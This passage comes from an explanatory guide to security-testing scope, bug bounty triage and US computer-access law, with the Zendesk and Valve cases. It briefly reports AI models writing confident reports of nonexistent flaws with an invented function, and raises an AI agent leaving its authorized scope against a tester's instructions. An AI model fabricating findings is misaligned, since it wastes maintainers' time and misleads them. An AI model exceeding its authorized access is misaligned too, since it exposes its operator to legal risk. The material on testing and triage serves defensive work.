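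Flaws in systems that the client did include can be just as dangerous, and there are many of them. In 2021 the Defense Department ran a trial program in which its contractors chose which systems outsiders could test, starting with 288. The contractors could have left out their worst systems, but researchers still sent 944 reports in the first nine months, of which 39 percent, or about 370, were actionable.

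Organizations also don't always fix the flaws that researchers report. Of 8,054 attempts to fix flaws reported to the department's main program, 2,024 failed, or about one in four. At the Department of Commerce, the auditors found that staff did not always fix reported flaws fully or on time.

### The odds of a clean result

How much a narrow scope hides depends on where the flaws are. Suppose that 10 of the hotel group's 200 hosts have a critical flaw, 2 among the 120 it maintains well and 8 among the 80 it neglects. Assume for simplicity that the group is allowed to test all 200 and that the testers find every flaw on the hosts they test, though the second assumption is generous.

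The testers have time for 40 hosts. If they draw these at random from all 200, the first flawed host escapes the draw with a probability of 160/200, because 160 hosts go untested. If it does escape, 159 of the 199 remaining places are untested, so the second flawed host escapes with a probability of 159/199. Continuing for all ten gives the chance that the testers find nothing:

160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191 ≈ 0.10

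If the client limits the draw to the 120 well-kept hosts, the testers can find at most two of the ten flaws. The chance that they find neither is:

80/120 × 79/119 ≈ 0.44

The client's choice made a clean result more than four times as likely without making any host safer. The table adds two other ways to choose 40 hosts, and a column for testers who catch each flaw on a tested host only half the time.

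| Where the 40 hosts come from | Flaws found on average, if testers miss none | Chance of a clean result, if testers miss none | Chance of a clean result, if testers miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all 200 | 2.0 | 10% | 34% |
| Random draw from the 120 well-kept hosts | 0.7 | 44% | 69% |
| 20 from each group | 2.3 | 6% | 28% |
| Random draw from the 80 neglected hosts | 4.0 | 0.3% | 10% |

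The last column matters because real testers miss things. If they spend half a day on each host and miss flaws at an ordinary rate, a company with ten critical flaws could quite easily get a clean report even when the hosts are chosen at random, and it probably will if only its well-kept hosts are tested.

An insurer can use the same figures to decide how much a clean report should change its mind. Suppose it first thought the group was equally likely to have these ten flawed hosts or none. If testers who miss nothing then find no flaws in a random sample of hosts, the insurer should lower the chance of the ten flawed hosts to about 9 percent. If the test covered well-kept hosts instead, a clean result should lower it only to about 31 percent. An insurer that doesn't know how the group chose the hosts can't tell which figure applies.

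The calculation treats all flaws as equally harmful, which is unfair to clients who choose well-kept hosts for good reasons. A company usually takes most care of the machines whose loss would hurt it most. The hotel group tests every booking server because a flaw there could expose card payments, which may matter more than eight flaws on forgotten marketing sites. However, an attacker can use a neglected machine to reach an important one. A marketing server that shares a network or an administrator's password with the booking system therefore deserves nearly as much attention as the booking system. If the two are separate, the client can reasonably test the booking system first.

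The random test finds two of the ten critical flaws on average, so the group could fix everything in the report and still have eight left. If one of the two was on a neglected host, it makes sense to check the other neglected hosts.

### Reading a report or summary letter

Most parties that rely on a test never see the full report. The client sends them a summary letter from the testing firm, usually a page or two long, which may contain little more than a sentence such as "We tested the company's external systems in May and found no critical vulnerabilities." That sentence could be true for every row of the table. A reader can fairly ask for the following.

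- **Coverage.** The letter should give the number of systems the client has as well as the number tested, and explain who chose them and how. "Forty hosts" means little without the 200. The hotel group's letter should add that it chose the 26 most sensitive hosts itself and the testers drew the other 14 at random.
- **Exclusions and their reasons.** For each group of untested systems, the reader needs to know roughly what they do, why they were left out and who decided. The letter should also mention anything that the client withdrew after testing began. It should make clear when the testers don't know whether the client's list was complete.
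- **Methods and starting point.** The letter should state what access the testers started with, along with any ban on deceiving staff or on particular tools.
- **Time.** The letter should include the dates and the number of tester-days. Half a day per host and a week per host can produce the same sentence about critical vulnerabilities.
- **Fixes.** "No critical vulnerabilities" might mean that the testers found none, or that they found six and the client has since dealt with them. In the second case the reader should know whether the testers checked the repairs or took the client's word for it.

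The client's reason for excluding a system suggests what to ask for next, such as a supplier's own test results or an account of what the client did instead of testing a fragile system. If the client gives no reason, the reader should treat the excluded system as untested, without assuming that the client is hiding something.

A ban on a testing method does not necessarily hide a whole class of flaws. Most programs forbid denial-of-service attacks, for instance, but a researcher may be able to recognize a weakness to them without overloading anything. In 2021 the Defense Department received critical reports that a simple script could take a website down, and it traced the problem to the settings of a file in WordPress, a common program for running websites. It judged 36 of these reports actionable. A letter can therefore list the methods that testers avoided separately from the weaknesses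 they did not look for.

Clients can reasonably object that a list of untested systems would be useful to a thief, so the letter can describe those systems without naming machines. For example, it could list "twelve hosts that suppliers run, which we did not test because the suppliers had not consented." An insurer would learn a good deal from that description, and it would be of very little use to a thief. The client can show the full exclusion log to a major customer under a confidentiality agreement.

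What a clean result permits the reader to conclude depends mainly on how the client and testers chose the systems:

| What the reader knows about the test | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| Testers drew 40 of 200 hosts at random | The testers found no critical flaw on those 40, and a large number of flawed hosts among the 200 is unlikely |
| The client chose the 40 hosts | The testers found no critical flaw on those 40 |
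| Testers tried to obtain a passport scan and failed | These testers did not reach the scans by the permitted routes in the time they had |
| Only that a test of "external systems" took place | Somebody tested something |

"A large number" in the first row can be more exact. If 13 or more of the 200 hosts had a critical flaw, testers who miss nothing would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding none in a random sample of 40. So if they find none, a reader can be fairly confident that no more than 12 hosts have one. This limit is useful for judging whether the company is careless in general. It is much less comforting to someone worried about a single break-in, since a thief may need only one flawed host, and if only one of the 200 is flawed, the random test misses it 80 percent of the time.

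A year without valid reports to a bug bounty program is good news if hundreds of skilled people were looking, but means almost nothing if the rewards were too low to attract anyone. The company can usually say how many researchers sent reports, which systems the reports concerned, and how many reports it rejected as out of scope.

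## Reporting and handling a finding outside the scope

Testers sometimes find a serious flaw outside the scope. They need a way to report it without exceeding their permission, and whoever receives the report has to decide whether to fix the flaw and whether to pay for the report. The software companies Valve and Zendesk had to fix flaws after their bounty programs had rejected accurate reports of them as out of scope. But reading reports takes a lot of time, and in 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used free program, received more than they could handle.

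### The hired tester's procedure

Suppose the hotel group's testers are examining one of its old marketing sites and find a username and password in a settings file that anyone can download. The login is for the supplier-run server where guests upload their passport scans. The group excluded that server from the test.

The testers should stop there. Trying the password even once would be an attempt to enter the server without the supplier's permission. If they stop, they won't know whether the password still works, since it may be years out of date. But the supplier can check in a minute whether the account still exists, and can change the password without knowing whether the old one worked.

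Next the testers record the file's address, the time, and how they came to open it, and save a screenshot with the password blacked out. They should also write down that they didn't log in, because if the supplier later finds a strange login in its records, the group will need to know whether the testers were responsible.

Testers report the finding to the contact named in the rules of engagement. If they have found a file that anyone could download, or signs that someone else has already broken in, they should telephone the same day instead of waiting for the final report. Testers who accidentally access the wrong server should report that too, with a list of what they touched.

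If the server needs further testing, the testers ask for a written extension that names the server, the permitted methods and the dates. Both the supplier and the hotel group have to sign it. The group could use the four days it held in reserve for the extra work.

The supplier may refuse, or may not answer before the test ends. The matter still goes in the report, in words like these:

> On May 14 we found a username and password for the passport upload server in a public file on a marketing site. We did not use them. We asked to test the server, and the supplier refused on May 16. We do not know whether the password works or whether the server has other flaws.

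If the group wanted to delete this entry because the server was never part of the test, testers who agreed would be helping their client hide the most important thing they found. The testers had permission to examine the site where the file was, and the passport scans were the reason for the test.

### Bounty hunters and other companies' flaws

A bounty hunter has no contract and usually no one to call. Her permission comes from a published policy, so she has to work out which kind of limit she has reached. If outsiders may not test the system, she stops and reports what she has already seen. She can ask for permission to continue, but she should treat silence as a refusal. If the flaw is of a type that earns no reward, she can keep testing within the rules, though she may not be paid.

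Both kinds of limit appear in HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, a list of exclusions for all programs on the platform. Most entries are minor findings, such as a missing cookie setting, which triagers close as invalid unless the finder demonstrates "clear security impact". But the list also includes overloading a system and deceiving staff, which nobody may try without explicit authorization. A hunter could do real damage by assuming the whole list is only about payment, or could fail to report a serious flaw by assuming the list forbids everything on it.

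Because of the exception for security impact, a report should open with what an attacker could do. A program is much more likely to reject "Your email settings are weak" than "A stranger can read your customers' support tickets." The hunter should also name the exclusion that seems to apply and explain why the flaw goes beyond it.

When hired testers find a flaw in a third party's system, they normally tell their client and let the client pass it on, since their contract probably limits what they can tell anyone else. A bounty hunter can write to the system's owner directly.

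The choice is harder if the owner is a software supplier with thousands of customers. Telling only the supplier leaves the customers exposed until it acts, but telling the customers increases the chance of a leak. A reasonable approach is to tell the supplier first and set a deadline for it to act. If the supplier has done nothing by then, the hunter can tell customers how to protect themselves without explaining how to carry out the attack. An early warning is much harder to justify when customers can do nothing to protect themselves.

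### Zendesk's support tickets, 2024

Zendesk sells software that turns emails to a company's support address into numbered tickets. In 2024 a 15-year-old bug hunter who gives his name only as Daniel reported that strangers could read those tickets. Each ticket's reply address contained the ticket's number, and the numbers ran in sequence, so an attacker could guess them. Anyone copied in on a reply could see the ticket's whole history, so an attacker who knew a customer's email address could forge a reply from that customer, copy himself in and read it.

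Zendesk's policy excluded "SPF, DKIM, DMARC issues", which involve three standards that help mail systems detect forged senders. A triager at HackerOne, which handled Zendesk's reports, rejected Daniel's under that exclusion about a week after he sent it. Daniel asked for somebody at Zendesk to look at it, but a HackerOne mediator replied instead. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *Mess Involving WordPress Partner HackerOne Highlights a Major Problem* (2024), a blog post very critical of HackerOne, reproduces the message. The mediator agreed that access to tickets was "a serious matter" but wrote that programs "have to draw clear lines around scope to manage expectations and workload".

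The exclusion makes sense for the reports Zendesk probably had in mind. Free tools can check a company's email settings in seconds, and a hunter can send the same complaint to hundreds of companies. But Daniel's report was about strangers reading confidential tickets, and the forged email was only the first step in the attack.

He then found that the flaw could also get him into companies' workspaces on Slack, a messaging service. Many companies let anyone with a company email address join. Daniel created an Apple account using a company's support address. Apple sent a verification code to that address, and Zendesk turned the email into a ticket. He opened his own ticket at the same moment to learn roughly what ticket number Apple's email had been given. He then sent replies that appeared to come from Apple to every nearby ticket number, copying himself in. This let him read the code, confirm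 the Apple account and use it to log in to the company's Slack.

Slack had tightened its own verification emails after another researcher described a similar attack in 2017. But it later let people log in through Apple, whose emails lacked that protection. Zendesk, Apple and Slack could each have tested their own product thoroughly and still missed the problem.

Daniel says he repeated the steps on hundreds of Zendesk and Slack installations, which raises questions about permission as well as disclosure. He spent about a week reporting the flaw to individual companies, and they paid him more than $50,000 altogether. Some switched off the feature that let people copy others into tickets, while others told him it was Zendesk's problem.

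Zendesk then asked him to keep the report confidential and to send proof of the Slack attack. It confirmed on July 2, 2024, that it had fixed the flaw, partly by holding back Apple's verification emails, but it did not pay him.

In a public statement, Zendesk said it had no evidence that anyone malicious had used the flaw. It also said Daniel had forfeited his reward because he broke the bounty terms by contacting third parties before the fix. The company has a point, because any of the people he told could have leaked a flaw that was still open. Daniel found the Slack attack after he first wrote to Zendesk, so the company's customers heard about something more serious than the report HackerOne had rejected. He could have sent the new evidence to Zendesk first and asked it to reconsider.

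The complaint is still weak, because HackerOne had turned Daniel down twice and the customers he told could protect themselves by changing a setting. A company that declines to deal with a flaw can hardly expect the finder to keep quiet about it. Zendesk also described the reward as forfeited, which is odd because HackerOne had already told him he wasn't eligible for one.

A commenter on Daniel's account argued that HackerOne had misread the policy. The commenter said Zendesk listed email-authentication issues as ineligible for a bounty on their own but did not include them in its separate list of forbidden tests, so researchers could test them and use them as one step in a larger attack. The mediator's message supports this reading, since it places the exclusion under the heading "Bounty Ineligible Issues". If the commenter is right, HackerOne treated a rule about payment as a reason to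 close the report.

The severity scores for the flaw also differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 7.5 out of 10, or high. Tenable's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), an entry from a security company, rates it 5.3, or medium. Both entries describe an attacker reading tickets but don't mention Slack. Companies that let people into Slack based on an email address were in more danger than either score suggests.

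### Valve's Steam client, 2019

In 2019 the researcher Vasily Kravets found a flaw in a Windows service that comes with Steam, Valve's online store for computer games. A malicious program with limited rights could use the flaw to take full control of the computer. According to bit-tech's *Valve's Steam hit by privilege escalation zero-day vuln*, Kravets's report was marked "not applicable" under an exclusion for attacks that need the ability to place files anywhere on the user's machine.

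Another researcher, Matt Nelson, had reported the same flaw in June and received the same answer, according to Computing's *Valve admits mistake in rejecting zero-day vulnerability report by security researcher*. Two rejections suggest that the problem was the rule, or how triagers understood it, rather than one careless reader. A second report of the same flaw is also a sign that criminals might find it.

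Valve refused to cover the Steam flaw but still asked one of the researchers not to disclose it, according to *A Zero-Day in Steam client for Windows affects over 100 Million users* (Paganini, 2019). The flaw became public in August. Valve released a fix, but a researcher soon said he could get around it. Valve had also banned Kravets from its program, so he published a second Steam flaw without first reporting it to the company.

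Valve then told The Register, in a statement published in *Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes* (2019), that it had meant to exclude only reports of Steam starting malware that was already on the computer and ran with the user's own rights. It blamed "misinterpretation of the rules" for the rejection of a more serious attack, and rewrote the rules to put such attacks expressly in scope. Valve called turning Kravets away a mistake, Horti reports in *Valve admits it mistakenly dismissed Steam security flaw*, but it did not promise to lift his ban.

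The exclusion Valve says it intended is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing by using Steam to start a program he could start anyway. Kravets's attack, however, gave the attacker new rights. Valve's and Zendesk's triagers both seem to have applied an exclusion based on how the attack began, when they should have considered what it let the attacker do. Writing the reason for an exclusion into the rule would help. Valve could exclude "attacks that give the attacker no new rights", and Zendesk could exclude "weak email settings, unless someone can use them to read or change data".

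### How to handle an out-of-scope report

The recipient should first decide whether to fix the flaw, and then whether to pay the finder. A triager who considers payment first may close the report before anyone who could fix the flaw has seen it. Customers also need the fix whether or not the finder has earned a reward.

Both decisions should depend mainly on how much harm the flaw could do. TechTarget's *How to determine out-of-scope bug bounty assets* excerpts a book by security researcher John Jackson, who suggests asking whether the flaw could expose extremely sensitive information, whether it could severely damage the company's reputation, and whether the company values the researcher and wants to reward them. Jackson applies these questions to two hypothetical flaws in systems that a company has excluded. He would pay for the first, which lets a researcher obtain an administrator's login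 and see clients' addresses. For the second, which reveals a server's software version and a few internal addresses, he suggests a small bonus or a t-shirt.

Jackson's question about valuing the researcher is a mistake because it encourages the company to treat the same flaw differently depending on who found it. His example of the administrator's login is also awkward, since the researcher uses the login on a system the company had excluded. Jackson reports that some program managers fear that paying for such findings encourages attacks on excluded systems, and in this example they are right. The company could pay for the report of the exposed login and make clear that using the login earns nothing extra.

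The managers' objection doesn't apply to someone who tested a permitted system and found a type of flaw the company normally doesn't reward, because paying that person doesn't encourage anything the company has forbidden. Managers also worry that if they pay for one out-of-scope report, they will have to pay for all of them. A published threshold, like the one Microsoft set for components it didn't write, would address this.

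A company could use rules like these:

| Finding | Repair | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded type of flaw on a permitted system, serious harm possible | At once | Yes, according to the harm |
| Excluded type of flaw on a permitted system, little harm possible | When convenient | No |
| Excluded system, and the finder stopped at the boundary | According to the harm | Yes, if the harm is serious |
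| Excluded system, and the finder went on to break in | According to the harm | Nothing for the break-in |
| Supplier's system | The company alerts the supplier | The supplier decides |

Someone other than the first triager should hear appeals, preferably an employee who can check the facts from inside the company. Jackson gives the example of a researcher who finds a database password in published code. If the database accepts logins only from the company's own network, neither the researcher nor an outside triager can tell whether the password works, but an employee can. A second person reviewed Daniel's appeal, but that person worked for the same platform and applied the same exclusion.

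Giving reasons also makes appeals easier to settle. Under curl's *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, the security team explains why it has rejected a report, so the finder can respond to the objection. A company that decides not to fix a flaw should tell the finder, and should not also ask them to keep the flaw secret.

### Studies of rejected reports

The Zendesk and Valve cases made the news because the companies' mistakes were unusually embarrassing, so they don't show how often triagers reject serious flaws. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and judged 1,400 invalid.

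These proportions differ greatly from what a typical program receives. Reviewers accepted 86 percent of the published reports, whereas curl's team confirms only about 15 percent of those it gets. A report becomes public only if the company and the researcher agree, and a company has little reason to publish a rejection it now regrets. The cases that would reveal most about bad scope decisions are therefore probably missing most often.

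Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejection into 15 categories, but only for reports of exposed information, which make up 9.4 percent of the collection. They separated problems with scope or policy from flaws in third-party services and from accurate findings that reviewers considered too minor to act on. One researcher reported that a website revealed the location of its files. The problem was real, but the reviewer took no action because the site was out of scope.

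Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research on 1,028 invalid reports that HackerOne had published. The most common reason for rejection was being out of scope, followed by false alarms. Reports were most often out of scope because of the type of flaw they described, which is also why Daniel's and Kravets's reports were ruled out of scope.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict reviewers' decisions on reports of exposed information. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 29 percent of the invalid reports from their text alone. Adding the program's list of permitted and excluded systems raised this only to 33 percent, and the model wrongly rejected more valid reports. When given similar past reports instead, with reasons for any rejection, it identified 86 percent. This suggests that a program could help researchers more by publishing a few rejected reports with explanations than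 by adding detail to its list of systems.

The finding on reputation is less certain. HackerOne gives researchers points for accepted reports and deducts them for bad ones. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of reports with very similar wording but different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60 percent) and the worse outcome in 66. In the other 38, the two researchers had equal scores.

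Reviewers may well trust familiar names, but other explanations are possible. An accepted report adds to a researcher's score, and experienced researchers may choose programs more likely to accept a given flaw. In one of the pairs, Palo Alto Software accepted a report, while Kubernetes rejected a similar one because it saw no sensitive action that an attacker could exploit. Both decisions could have been correct. A better test would hide researchers' names from half of a program's reviewers.

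### The cost of reading every report

Someone has to read each report to find out whether it is useful. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve*, asked 90 maintainers of open-source software to rate the difficulties of reviewing bounty reports. The maintainers found it hardest to deal with the pressure to review and with hunters who cared mainly about money or about getting their finding into the public catalogue of flaws.

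curl, which transfers data over the internet, has billions of installations. In September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, as Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, explained. Stenberg, a curl developer, wrote that assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a security problem at all.

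AI models made this worse by producing long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one with an invented function and crash. curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but this proved a mistake. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards.

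The junk reports then largely stopped, but the total kept rising. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in April that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI-written reports became common. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement in quality came from ending them.

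By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. If each report took two people four hours each, one a day would take 56 hours of work a week. Accurate reports don't reduce the load, because a maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly but has to study a plausible claim.

curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Then, from October 26, it began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public list of bugs, where anyone can help assess them. Only more serious flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged less than high in severity.

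Publishing a list of unfixed flaws is an alternative to excluding minor ones, but it would suit few companies. Attackers can also read a public list, so a hotel group that published even a medium-severity flaw in its booking site before fixing it would put its guests' data at risk.

In November, after curl's maintainers requested a scan, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 reports in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it described. Most of the reports therefore identified a real defect but wrongly classed it as a security problem.

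Working out what an attacker could gain is therefore still the slow part of triage, and judging every report by its impact would add to that work. Programs can limit this work by asking finders to state the attacker's gain in the first few lines, and by closing a report under an exclusion only if that statement is missing or plainly wrong. They should not demand a complete demonstration, because that gives researchers a reason to go further into other people's systems. Zendesk's engineers could have used their own test company to check whether forged emails gave access to a Slack workspace.

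## Legal authorization and safe-harbor terms

The law also limits how far a researcher may go into someone else's system. Laws against computer misuse generally depend on authorization, which means permission from someone entitled to give it. A tester who types a guessed password into a ferry company's website is doing her job if the company agreed to this. If she types the same password into a booking server run by the company's contractor, without the contractor's permission, she may be committing a crime, even though the two acts look the same on her screen. A badly drawn scope therefore leaves some of the client's systems untested, but the more serious risk is to the tester, who could be prosecuted.

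### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. "Without authorization" covers outsiders who have no permission, and "exceeds authorized access" covers people who may use part of a computer but enter a part they may not. The Act applies to every computer connected to the internet. Penalties under this provision range from a fine to ten years in prison, and a victim who suffers damage or loss can also sue.

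The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) settled part of what it means to exceed authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a license-plate database after a man offered him about $5,000 as part of an FBI sting. His department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Act, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. The majority held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so searching it for an improper reason did not violate the Act.

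The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", because a person either can enter an area or can't. This mostly helps testers, because breaking a rule about the purpose of a search does not turn permitted access into a crime. But the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers, such as a login page, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies count too. A commentator in Lawfare was disappointed by this, but read another footnote as a hint that logins are what matter.

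A scope document is a policy, so if a policy alone can make access unauthorized, excluding a server from scope may be enough to make entering it a crime, even when the server has no password. Project DISCO suggested that contracts might bind insiders, who have agreed to them, while outsiders would be liable only if they crossed a technical barrier. On that view, oddly, the written scope creates more legal risk for a hired tester who signed the rules of engagement than for a stranger who signed nothing.

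Lower courts have also read the Act narrowly. In a dispute between LinkedIn and a company called hiQ, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent cases, notes that a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A researcher who complies with the Act can therefore still be liable for breaching a website's terms.

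In the latest of these cases, in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI browser assistant from Amazon's website. The assistant worked through the user's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court reasoned that the Act applies to persons and the assistant is a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The court limited its ruling to this design and left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract.

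This suggests that when a tester runs an AI agent from her own machine, she, not the agent's developer, accesses whatever the agent reaches. It is harder to say whether she does so "intentionally" when the agent leaves the scope against her instructions, and the court had no reason to consider that question.

### The Justice Department's policy

The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual last updated in May 2022, says federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges under the Act if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such computers or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

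Under the policy, prosecutors will not argue that someone's permission ended automatically when they broke a contract. They would therefore not treat a researcher as unauthorized solely because a bounty program declares that "any breach of these rules withdraws your authorization." The company can still withdraw permission expressly, for example with a clear letter telling the researcher to stop. Once she has received and understood it, the department considers her unauthorized.

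The policy also has an exception for contracts and policies that completely forbid access to particular files, databases or accounts. A rule such as "do not open the payroll database" fits that exception fairly well, but a ban on automated scanning doesn't. So testers should probably treat an excluded database as a more serious legal boundary than an excluded method.

The table applies these rules to the ferry company and gives the likely position under federal law. State law or a contract could change the result.

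| What the researcher does | The company's policy | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a booking in her own second account | Allows it | Authorized |
| Runs a forbidden scanning tool on the listed site, without damage | Bans the method | Prosecution unlikely, though the company might claim breach of contract |
| Reads public pages on an unlisted site | Does not authorize testing there | Probably lawful, at least in the Ninth Circuit |
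| Changes the booking number and opens a stranger's booking | Exceeds the permitted depth | Prosecutors could charge her, but should decline if this was good-faith research |
| Logs in to the contractor's server with a password she found | Excludes the server | A typical violation |

The stranger's booking closely resembles an example in the policy. Prosecutors may charge a web service user who has permission to open only his own account but opens someone else's.

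The policy gives much weaker protection than a law would. It guides only federal prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It does not stop the company from suing, and state prosecutors can apply their own laws, such as California's computer-access statute. The department could also rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Permission after the fact

In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), a case with unusually bad facts, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot retroactively authorize a researcher's actions that went beyond the permission given at the time.

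In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub. They found keys to the company's cloud storage in the code and used them to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and some of his colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a confidentiality agreement that described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty program and didn't mention that they had downloaded anything.

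A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony one knows about). On appeal, Sullivan argued that there was no felony to conceal because the agreement had retroactively authorized the hackers. The court rejected this argument: "An actor's authorization, or lack thereof, is assessed at the moment of access."

The judges thought that letting companies change their terms retroactively would also be bad for honest researchers, because a company could withdraw permission today for what someone did yesterday. Criminals could also steal data first and then demand a change to the bounty rules as part of the ransom.

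The court amended its opinion in November 2025 without changing this holding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions now quote the sentence about the moment of access, so trial judges there are likely to rely on it.

This is why a written extension of scope has to come before the test. Suppose that on Tuesday the hotel group's testers had tried the password they found for the passport server, and had obtained the supplier's signature on Wednesday. Tuesday's login would still be unauthorized, even if the supplier chose not to complain or prosecutors declined the case. It would not help much that anyone could have downloaded the file containing the password. The hacker in Uber's 2014 breach also found the key in publicly available code.

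The Security Innovation Network, a cybersecurity group, warned that the decision could discourage companies and researchers from disclosing flaws (Dinzeo, 2025, *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*). Companies may become more nervous about researchers who stray slightly outside the scope. But Sullivan's case involved a large theft of data, a payment, and false statements to a regulator, which makes it very different from one where a company learns of a small overstep and deals with it openly.

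A better reason for concern is a footnote in the opinion, where the court expressly left open whether a bug bounty program can authorize access even in advance. Bug bounty practice assumes that it can. The Justice Department's policy, under which prosecutors will not charge someone who was given access by a person with the authority to grant it, supports that assumption. Still, a researcher in California who relies on a published bounty policy does so without a decision from her appeals court on whether it can authorize her access.

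### HackerOne's standard text

A safe harbor is an organization's promise not to take legal action over research that meets stated conditions. In 2022, HackerOne introduced the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard version that programs on its platform can adopt. HackerOne now applies it to every new program unless the client asks to opt out.

The statement covers researchers who do good-faith security research, whether or not they are the first to report a flaw or earn a bounty for it. HackerOne defines such research in almost the same words as the Justice Department, which is sensible because researchers can then plan their work around one standard instead of two.

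The company then declares that it considers such research "authorized activity". This is the most valuable part of the text because, if the company promised only not to sue, the access could still be unauthorized and a prosecutor could act on that. The company also makes the declaration before the researcher starts, which is when authorization counts under the *Sullivan* decision.

The company waives any of its terms of service that conflict with good-faith research. Ordinary website terms often forbid probing, and breaking them can be expensive, as it was for hiQ. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections on "the applications in scope". The promise covers bypassing because US copyright law restricts it separately.

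These promises apply to research done while the program is active and with "a good faith effort to comply with our program guidelines". Because the terms require only an effort, a researcher who misreads a list of domains can still meet them. IBM's (2025) safe-harbor policy starts from nearly the same definition but protects researchers only if they comply with it. IBM also requires them to avoid harm to IBM as well as to individuals and the public. This gives researchers less certainty than HackerOne's wording does, because a company embarrassed by a published flaw might well consider itself harmed.

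If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. This could help her defense considerably, but it doesn't commit the company to paying her legal fees.

Researchers might expect three more protections, and HackerOne recommends all of them in its guidance to clients:

- Safe harbor should apply by default to good-faith research that the researcher reports responsibly, without her having to accept extra terms when she submits the report.
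- The organization should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't.
- The organization may not remove the protection retroactively.

None of HackerOne's three recommendations appears in its statement, so a client that adopts the statement has not clearly promised to follow them. The guidance also does not specify who would settle a dispute. GitHub, by contrast, reserves the "sole right" to determine whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. That is worse for researchers, but they can at least read it beforehand. HackerOne could fix the problem with its statement by moving the recommendations into it.

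The missing promise not to withdraw authorization retroactively probably matters least. If a bounty policy can authorize access at all, then by the reasoning in *Sullivan* a company could not do so, at least under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Excluded systems and other companies' systems

HackerOne tells its clients, "Adopting a Safe Harbor does not change the program scopes." Scope still depends on the systems the program explicitly includes. A researcher who sees the safe-harbor badge on a program's page learns how the company will treat permitted research, but does not gain permission to test anything outside that scope.

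The statement is less clear about what happens if she tests an excluded system anyway. She could argue that a careful test of an excluded server is in good faith, since the definition of good faith doesn't mention scope. But the promise not to sue requires an effort to follow the guidelines, and the specific protection for bypassing technical barriers covers only applications in scope. Someone who knowingly attacks an excluded server is hardly making that effort, but someone redirected there from a permitted page probably is. The best reading seems to be that the statement covers accidents but not deliberate trespass, though relying on that reading in court would be risky.

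A company could remove much of the doubt by publishing a sentence such as "If you reach one of our excluded systems by accident, stop and tell us, and we authorize the access up to that point." The authorization would not be retroactive because the company would have published it beforehand.

As with a penetration test, the company cannot give permission for systems that belong to someone else, and the statement includes a warning that its promises do not bind the owners of those systems. The contractor that runs the ferry company's booking server could sue a researcher even if the ferry company had thanked them. Likewise, no promise from Zendesk could have protected Daniel from Apple or Slack. Even a signed letter helps only if the signer was entitled to give permission, as two testers learned when they were arrested in an Iowa courthouse in 2019.

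GitHub offers a partial remedy. If a report affects another company's service, GitHub may share parts of it that don't identify the researcher, but only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's written commitment not to sue or call the police over the report. GitHub won't share her identity without her written permission, though the other company could still identify her from its own records. Other programs could easily copy this clause.

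### Research on AI systems

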